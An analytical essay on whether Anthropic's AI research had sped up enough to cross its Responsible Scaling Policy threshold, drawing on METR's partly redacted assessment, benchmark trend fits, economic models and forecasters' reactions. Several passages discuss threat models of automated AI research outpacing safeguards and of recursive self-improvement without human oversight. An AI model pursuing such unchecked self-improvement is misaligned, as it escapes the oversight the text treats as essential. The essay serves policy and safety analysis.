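Two days later, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the threshold for AI research was much too high. Doubling the pace of progress is a 100% speedup, and he asked for another threshold somewhere between what Claude Opus 4.6 could do and the point at which "the singularity starts right about now". He had asked two chatbots how much Opus 4.6 would have sped up progress, and they suggested about 9% and 30%. He would have bet on more. These answers are weak evidence, since a model has no special knowledge of its own effect on research. But his argument doesn't depend on them, because a company with a threshold at 100% has no prescribed response to a 50% speedup.

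For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its models are safe. Mowshowitz also asked who would judge whether the argument was strong, and assumed that each company would judge its own. He did not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do this, though he acknowledged that giving a government the power to veto models has dangers too. He also thought that the planned responses dealt with theft, misuse and bad goals already present in a model, but missed the main danger of automated research, that capabilities could rise faster than anyone can handle.

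Williams and Freund shared some of Mowshowitz's concerns but reached a conclusion closer to Karnofsky's. They wrote that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have sent the world a signal that a worrying report cannot. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. They thought the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exit when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option. The second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding only a little to the danger, even if it was adding a lot.

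Williams and Freund also gave weight to what Anthropic had added. It now publishes a list of safety goals and Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. It did not weaken any existing safeguard. Still, Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund thought it could have promised more without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like the RSP might copy the retreat without the new reports.

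Their sharpest criticism uses Anthropic's own reasoning. If being careful alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, then only rules that bind every company will work, and Anthropic should have campaigned harder for them. Karnofsky's pessimism about regulation explains why such a campaign might fail, but a company whose policy depends on those rules should still try to get them.

The November determination is a first test of Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Less than nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the acceleration threshold. Under the old policy, that declaration would have required Anthropic to have security against state-level thieves or stop, and the company would probably have been more reluctant to make it. Karnofsky could see the declaration as the candor he predicted, though Mowshowitz could reply that it came easily because Anthropic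 had already removed most of the consequences.

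## How fast was Anthropic's research going when it filed?

When Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, its models were probably improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate comes from METR, which had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November, three days after the amendment. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Progress that used to take a year would take about nine months at 1.3 times the earlier pace and four months at three times.

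### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to do the study. During the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the AI industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

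METR saw far more than outsiders usually do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list: metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning (the two main stages of training), computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys. METR also used the date each model became available to most employees. A model can start speeding up research on that date, even if the company releases it months later or never.

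METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

The bigger limit is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but not what had been removed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's complaint that readers must rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

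Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the RSP, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had allowed the study at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. The public can examine little beyond the benchmark scores, which METR did not consider its best evidence.

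### From test scores to an acceleration factor

The benchmark scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index because a single benchmark is informative for only a few years. Early models fail nearly every question on a hard test, and later models answer nearly every one correctly.

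It does this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In a standard form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Not every model has to take every test, as long as enough tests overlap to link them together.

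Anthropic's index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with a score on Epoch's public index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. If he is right, AECI is better for judging whether models are getting more useful for AI research, but worse for judging their general abilities.

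To measure acceleration, analysts plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Each line's slope is the number of points gained per year, and the acceleration factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent slope on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that this is 1.9 times the earlier slope, so the earlier slope would have been about 15 points a year. By that estimate, Anthropic's models made nearly two years of progress at the old pace between October 2025 and October 2026.

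METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. This understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score and not, as Brinsa explains, the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. These assumptions matter because nobody can observe difficulty directly. The bigger the jump in difficulty to the hardest tests, the more a recent model that passes them has improved. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data cannot rule out the low figures.

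The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later climb look steeper than it was, in which case 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them would distort the comparison and the higher estimate would be more reliable. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

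METR's overall judgment that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 also draws on the redacted evidence. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. It applies only to "well-specified" tasks, where someone can state the problem clearly and grade the answer.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's tentative, subjective estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace, not 80% of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

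METR, which saw the figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster progress. Anthropic's computing power grows every year, so it could explain faster progress only if that growth had sped up. In the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the unusually capable Claude Mythos Preview might have used more computing power than the trend would predict, because leaks described a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. If that were the full explanation, progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. METR's access makes its view more credible than guesses from leaks, but dprkay wonders whether it rules out a one-time jump in computing power or only a lasting change in its growth.

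Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speedup. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. A third favored an explanation that appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

The interviews do show how AI could have sped up the research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's research was much faster in October, but AI was mostly helping people do it. Staff saw only early signs of models working more independently on parts of training.

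METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, but that AI accounted for most of the difference by October 2026. This is plausible, since the models improved a great deal over that period. But on the chart, the pace rises once and then stays roughly steady, so AI would have had to take over from the earlier causes at about the rate they faded, which would be something of a coincidence.

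The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in a comment on METR's findings in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic may just have had the same speedup as OpenAI, a year later. Progress at the industry's frontier roughly doubled its pace around the middle to end of 2024. Most of that came from OpenAI, which had begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. If agents had since added another doubling, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace, and it is not.

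This is a serious objection to the 80% estimate, though not to the estimate that the pace has doubled. METR's account is consistent with part of this objection, since delayed gains from reinforcement learning could have caused the acceleration in late 2025. But METR says those gains no longer explain most of the acceleration. Cotra notes that METR's reasons are redacted, so nobody outside can properly compare the two explanations.

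### Why doubling progress takes much more than twice the labor

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires a 2x to 3x speedup in software, which in turn requires a speedup of about 4x to 9x in labor, or perhaps 10x once the easy ideas are gone. Each step rests on assumptions, some of which change the answer a lot.

The first step is from overall progress to software. Computing power and software multiply, so the doublings that each contributes in a year add up. If overall progress goes r times as fast and computing power grows as before, software has to make up the difference:

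software speedup = r + (r − 1) × (doublings from computing power ÷ doublings from software)

If computing power and software contributed equally to past progress, as in the RSP's example with 3 and 3, software must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. With the growth figures in the 2024 version of the RSP (4.2-fold a year from computing power and 8.4-fold from better methods), the required speedup is about 2.7 times. Both speedups are within Cotra's range. If computing power had contributed more than software, the required speedup would be above 3.

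Cotra's square-root rule, which relates software progress to labor, comes from a simple formula in economics called the Cobb–Douglas function. In this formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to labor raised to some power α, times computing power for experiments raised to the power 1 − α. The square root corresponds to an α of one half. If computing power is fixed, labor must increase by a factor of the software speedup raised to the power 1/α.

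The table shows how much depends on α.

| Software speedup | Labor matters more (α = 2/3) | Equal (α = 1/2) | Computing power matters more (α = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |

The middle column is Cotra's range of 4 to 9. Nobody knows the right value of α, and it may change if a lab learns to get more out of each experiment.

The result is even more sensitive to METR's headline figure. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of either 1.3 or 3. If α is one half and computing power and software used to contribute equally, an acceleration of 1.3 requires software progress to be 1.6 times as fast and labor to rise about 2.6-fold. An acceleration of 3 requires software progress to be five times as fast and labor to rise 25-fold.

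The estimate also depends on how much of the speedup is due to AI. Suppose overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and the other 20% also comes from better software. Then AI has made software progress only about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and the increase in labor due to AI is a little over fourfold, at the bottom of Cotra's range.

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, however, to account for diminishing returns. In the past, Anthropic offset them by hiring more people and buying more chips, but hiring cannot grow much faster than it already does, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost just to sustain the new pace. If a new technique has made progress easier, as reinforcement learning may have, the required boost is smaller.

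Ten times the staff would not be enough for a tenfold speedup, because ten people have to coordinate and rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have given Anthropic the same speedup.

The agreement with the staff's own figure of 12 is weaker evidence than it appears, because that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and they would never have started some of the tasks they now finish quickly.

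In the summer of 2026, METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's earlier report that its staff were merging eight times as much code. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's modeling and conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, doubling labor speeds up overall progress by only about 20% in Cotra's model with equal weights throughout.

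### How reliable is the estimate?

The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on a few recent models, several of which Anthropic has never released. Because the unreleased models continue the steeper trend, Mowshowitz thinks they rule out the theory that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz was always skeptical of that theory, but says one could reasonably argue for it from the public models alone. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

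But there could have been both a jump and a smaller change in slope. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to start using the new model, gives a slope of 1.69 times the earlier one. On this reading, the pace for most of 2026 was more like 1.5 times the old one, and the doubling is recent. Two of the unreleased models also have the same dates as public ones. They may be different versions of the same underlying models, in which case the chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

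Anthropic's own estimates have also changed. In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. A later card, for a Haiku model, put it at about 1.7, and METR's figure, which includes the newest internal models, is 1.9. If the pace had changed once and then held steady, adding models should not keep raising the estimate. The rise could mean that progress is still accelerating, or just that the series is short enough for each new model to shift the estimate a lot.

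The estimated pace also depends on the shape of the curve. To test whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI considered seven kinds of trend, including a single straight line, a line with a breakpoint and several smooth curves. A line with a breakpoint places all of the acceleration at one moment. If the pace has been rising steadily, the slope after the breakpoint is an average over the year and understates the pace reached by October. The starting point also matters, because Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster.

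Benchmarks can also mislead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal tests, which would inflate their scores. Much of research doesn't resemble a test, and a model may run an experiment perfectly but be no help in deciding which one to try next. METR's figure could therefore be accurate for what it measures and still overstate how much the models have improved at research.

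If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have had a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are about as capable. In November, OpenAI published data on its own research, which Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, took as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of tokens had risen about 900% since July and code per contributor roughly eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off, as one would expect if computing power limits how many experiments people can run. This is evidence against the idea that researchers now get through ten times as much work, though research could still be faster if AI helps people choose better experiments.

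OpenAI also released figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning, and these suggest the opposite. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did in 2022–2025. But the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and in March it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Applying that much research at once would produce a sudden drop in loss. gw thinks METR should have discussed this explanation, which would need to be ruled out before crediting AI.

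Anthropic has since released its own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cautioned that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it can miss much of what AECI is supposed to capture. The post also refers to an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, as *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) pointed out. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has 179.4. At 29 points a year, the gap is about three months of progress. Another commenter thought the new score was on trend, which modestly supports a lasting change in pace.

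On 20 November, METR also presented its latest evaluations of publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This makes it harder for a company to tell how fast its research is going, because the measurements become less reliable when they start to matter most.

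Anthropic's models were probably improving faster in October 2026 than before late 2025. A reasonable best guess is about twice as fast, although 1.5 times as fast would also fit much of the public data. AI's share of the speedup is the weakest part of the estimate, because it depends most on what Anthropic redacted.

### How forecasters reacted

Many forecasters had not expected this so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that AI companies would double the speed of their internal research around the beginning of 2028. By METR's estimate, Anthropic doubled its overall rate of progress, which is harder, more than a year earlier than that.

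Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. If the speedup feeds on itself, Cotra wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most outside researchers had projected a later date, including the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Four days later, that group sharply shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* unanimously forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

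Mowshowitz barely changed his forecast. He had expected this kind of acceleration and was surprised that so many others, including METR's team, had not. In his view, people inside the companies had been saying for some time that things were moving this fast. He made a small change because of METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

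In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to be able to do all of AI research considerably sooner than he did before, because AI is already better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will keep accelerating after that. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips, better models have to supply more research labor, that labor has to lead to more research, and the research has to produce better models.

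Davidson thinks the report is strong evidence for the first of these links and weaker evidence for the others. If METR is right, the pace has roughly doubled with only labor growing faster, which contradicts some economists' argument that extra labor would hardly help without faster growth in computing power. But computing power could still become the bottleneck later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger models, which researchers cannot build without more chips. Davidson is therefore unsure whether runaway acceleration will happen, and is less convinced of it than the AI Futures Project seems to be. This only partly reassures him, because even without runaway acceleration he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think people could handle that.

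## Do the filing and the policy describe the same line, and had it been crossed?

The November amendment contains two warnings about faster AI research. The general one is that AI could significantly accelerate the development of its own successors and that safeguards might not keep up. The specific one, and the only one Anthropic ties to the RSP, is that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic did not tell investors that it expected its safeguards to fail within weeks, although combining the two warnings would suggest that.

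### How the wording compares

Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly". The best guide to its meaning is the company's August 2026 Risk Report, the periodic assessment of catastrophic risk that the RSP requires. Brinsa reports that Anthropic described its research there as significantly faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic therefore uses "significantly" for speedups that fall short of the acceleration threshold. The general warning would be true at a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5, and by the company's own account, a significant speedup had already happened by the summer.

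The filing's specific warning describes the same line as the policy, since it refers to the policy by name and uses its term "dramatically". But it gives investors much less detail, describing the line as roughly a doubling of the pace attributable to AI. Only the policy explains that the pace must be double two different baselines, and that even greater acceleration must seem likely to follow.

It is harder to tell when "may imminently meet" applies. Anthropic cited its expectations for future models and said no current model exceeded the threshold, which sounds like a prediction about the next model. But the acceleration threshold is a rate of progress, measured across a series of models. Anthropic still judges the threshold one model at a time in its system cards, which is why it could give different answers in the Claude Mythos 5.2 card and the prospectus, a day apart.

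Under the policy, Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. If the company firmly expected on 2 November that its next models would arrive at double the pace, it had already met that condition, and "imminently" was the wrong word. If it thought this was merely possible, "may" was right and the threshold was still ahead. The difference between "imminent" and "already" therefore depended partly on Anthropic's confidence in its forecast, which could have grown between 2 and 10 November without any change in the laboratory. In Anthropic's defense, it was still assessing its data, and it might have been sure of the pace but unsure of the cause.

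The threshold's definition does not mention safeguards, although Anthropic has the threshold because it fears that progress will outrun safety work. The closest the definition comes to naming a consequence is its condition that further acceleration seem likely. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by doubling its pace, yet avoid the harm Anthropic warns of because its security and monitoring kept up. A laboratory could also suffer that harm below the threshold if it sped up by 50% while its safety work stood still.

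Anthropic has given some idea of how far apart it thinks the threshold and the danger are. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a passage from August in which the company calls a doubling of the pace "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". The threat itself is a year in which AI research done by AI compounds, producing an effective scaleup of something like 10³ to 10¹⁰. In the RSP's worked example, where a baseline year brings a ninefold scaleup, this formula converts those figures into years of ordinary progress:

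years of progress = log(scaleup) ÷ log(9)

At ninefold growth a year, the threshold of two years of progress in one is an 81-fold scaleup. A thousandfold scaleup is a little over three years of progress, and a 10¹⁰-fold scaleup is about ten and a half, so the warning would come somewhat before the danger. But the ninefold figure is only an illustration. With the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated in 2024, a thousandfold scaleup is slightly less than two years of progress, so the warning would come at about the point where the danger begins.

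### Faster research with people in charge

Anthropic also reaches the RSP's automated R&D threshold if its models can replace all its research staff, which is roughly what talk of AI building its successors suggests. Neither Anthropic nor METR thought this had happened. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR's November assessment found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet contribute anything highly significant to the central parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life".

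Anthropic has a test, CoBench, for how close its models are to replacing its researchers. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August Risk Report, the model has to find the root cause of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that its staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably, and it thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

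Since a later model can score lower than its predecessor, differences of a few points do not mean much. The test also covers only part of the job, because someone had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving. Mowshowitz agrees that Claude cannot replace the research staff, but finds 62.8% remarkably high. He also notes that many engineers were starting to say the company could replace its junior employees within several months.

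The acceleration threshold, by contrast, does not depend on who leads the research, so when the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it did not mean that Claude had taken over. But that may happen soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work already automated.

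Anthropic also treats speed and control as separate questions elsewhere. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes separate measurements of how much AI research is performed by AI and how well people oversee what AI agents do. On 4 December, more than three weeks after the company declared the acceleration threshold met, Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", citing uncertainty about alignment. The line he describes is well beyond a doubling of the pace.

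### What Anthropic concluded in August

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D at very low. METR reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR based its agreement largely on evidence that had appeared since the report, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of the model automating a whole field. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which give early warning of a change.

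The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low and did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. But it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models did so well that the scores no longer showed improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing development broadly, although it kept Model 2 for internal use.

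Anthropic supported its "not yet" with its capability index, AECI, on which the Opus models were on the extrapolated trend line. Mythos was several months ahead of the trend, but Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump. If so, the jump was not evidence of the kind of acceleration the policy is about. Mowshowitz found the steady trend hard to reconcile with everything else he was seeing. He considered whether progress was getting harder and masking AI's contribution, but thought this "a stretch".

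The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

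METR is right about this. A laboratory that progresses 1.97 times as fast as before makes two years of progress in a year and about six days, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research anywhere near that precisely. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, and because the company suspected that its estimate was too high, it had reason to say the figure was below two. But the statement left out the most useful information, which is that the company found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

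METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold" at the time. These findings are compatible because the threshold measures speed and was supposed to be crossed before the danger arrived. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. That gives METR some incentive to be lenient with them, so its disagreement with Anthropic carries more weight than it otherwise would.

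"Plausible" is still a weak word, and METR did not find that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had also used "plausible" in private, and the two disagreed mostly about what the public should have been told.

### From "in line with current trends" to "met"

Two weeks after the Risk Report, Anthropic used different wording in its September card for Mythos 5.1. It wrote that the model's ability to speed up internal AI research was "in line with current trends", and that METR's external testing was consistent with its assessment. This is reassuring only if the reader knows what the trend is. If research is already speeding up, a model that continues the trend speeds it up further, and a company could write the same sentence about every model, both before and after crossing the threshold.

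Later that month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. This was a minimum, so it did not contradict the private August estimate of just below two. It may also have come from a different measure. But someone who followed only the public documents would have seen "not yet by a factor of 2" in August and "at least 1.5" in September, and could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was still some way from the threshold. Then, in early November, the company told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

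A week later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected sharply in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's label for the risks from automated R&D. His complaint is understandable given METR's findings a few days earlier, but the card covered one new model, whereas METR had estimated the pace of the whole series.

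Mowshowitz, who no longer took risk thresholds literally, had predicted in August that if a model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, a company in this position would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expected a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the line even if it was technically below it. He disliked this, because a commitment fixed in advance is worth little if people honor it only when they agree with the result.

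Anthropic's record partly fits the prediction. The company added the harder historical baseline to the policy on 8 July, one week before the date for which METR later found a crossing plausible. It gave a sensible reason for the change, and nothing public suggests it had a particular result in mind. Four months later, it declared the stricter threshold met, when it could have cited the uncertainty and declared nothing. That counts against the idea that it would ignore a crossing.

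### Cotra's case for "already"

Four days after the amendment, Cotra made the fullest public argument that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra reduced the policy's test to two main conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI rather than computing power or other inputs. METR had found roughly a doubling over the past year and judged that AI was responsible for most of it. Cotra concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

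Four days later, Anthropic agreed with Cotra's conclusion but not with the argument for it. Cotra had relied on progress that had already happened, whereas Anthropic said its determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models. The company has therefore never publicly accepted that its observed pace had doubled as the policy defines it. Whether the pace had doubled depends on how one applies the policy's baselines to METR's numbers.

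METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may be the wrong period for the policy's historical baseline. It includes a slow stretch for Anthropic, so the company's fastest sustained pace may have been higher. It also includes months in which AI was already helping, and a baseline without that help might be lower. *When AI builds itself* says that Anthropic's output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out as a research preview in February 2025, so about eight of METR's nineteen baseline months fall after its release.

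Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on small differences in the baseline. If its models now gain about 29 points a year on AECI, the baseline must be 14.5 points or less for the pace to have doubled. METR's main estimate implies a baseline of about 15. A baseline of 17 would mean progress is 1.7 times as fast, still some way below the threshold, while a baseline of 14 would mean it is slightly more than twice as fast and Anthropic has crossed it.

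The policy's threshold also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. Cotra's short version omits this baseline, and METR's figures fall further short of double when measured against it. By METR's estimates, Anthropic without AI would still progress at about 1.18 times the old pace, so AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

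The table gives this ratio for METR's central figure and the two speeds that would not have surprised METR, under different assumptions about how much of the increase is due to AI.

| Pace compared with the old one | AI caused half the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

Anthropic passes this test only if the ratio is at least two. If AI's share is 80%, the overall pace has to reach about 2.7 times the old one. So on METR's central estimates, the speedup Anthropic had observed by October probably fell short of the policy's full test, even though it came close to doubling the historical pace. The result could change if good ideas are becoming scarce, because the company might then have slowed down without AI, and AI's contribution would be larger than the table shows.

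This matters more than the policy's explicit attribution test, which Anthropic passes if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A share of 80% easily passes, and 50% might too. But the share also determines the pace that Anthropic would expect without AI, so a lower share makes the threshold much harder to reach. In the August report, for example, Anthropic saw Mythos well above the trend, attributed the jump to something other than AI and concluded that it had not reached a factor of two. If AI had caused the jump, the same chart would have been evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

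Davidson points out that people who doubt AI's role still have to explain the faster progress. If the extra labor from AI did not cause it, research effort must be yielding more progress than before, for example because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. That would be an important change, but it would not meet Anthropic's threshold.

The last condition, that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration, is easier to meet. METR foresaw no bottleneck, and even Davidson's doubts about runaway acceleration are mostly about what happens after AI can do all of AI research.

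The policy allows Anthropic to use a forecast, which avoids much of this difficulty. The company's observed pace may have passed one baseline and missed the other, but a somewhat faster pace next year would pass both. This may be why Anthropic based its determination on future models. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check the determination.

### The yardstick and the delay

Anthropic could also get a different answer by measuring something else, because the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index. Kaplan's December response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to go past a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

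Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, so GPT-4.5 should be the better model, but it scored 137 on AECI and o3 scored 149. Companies can also shift their loss figures by changing how they train or how they format the test. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

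The Sonnet models also show that the historical baseline is hard to pin down. The policy requires a baseline of at least three "model generations", and it is unclear whether these models count as three or one. Their AECI scores look like three steps of progress, but their loss looks like that of one model that Anthropic kept improving.

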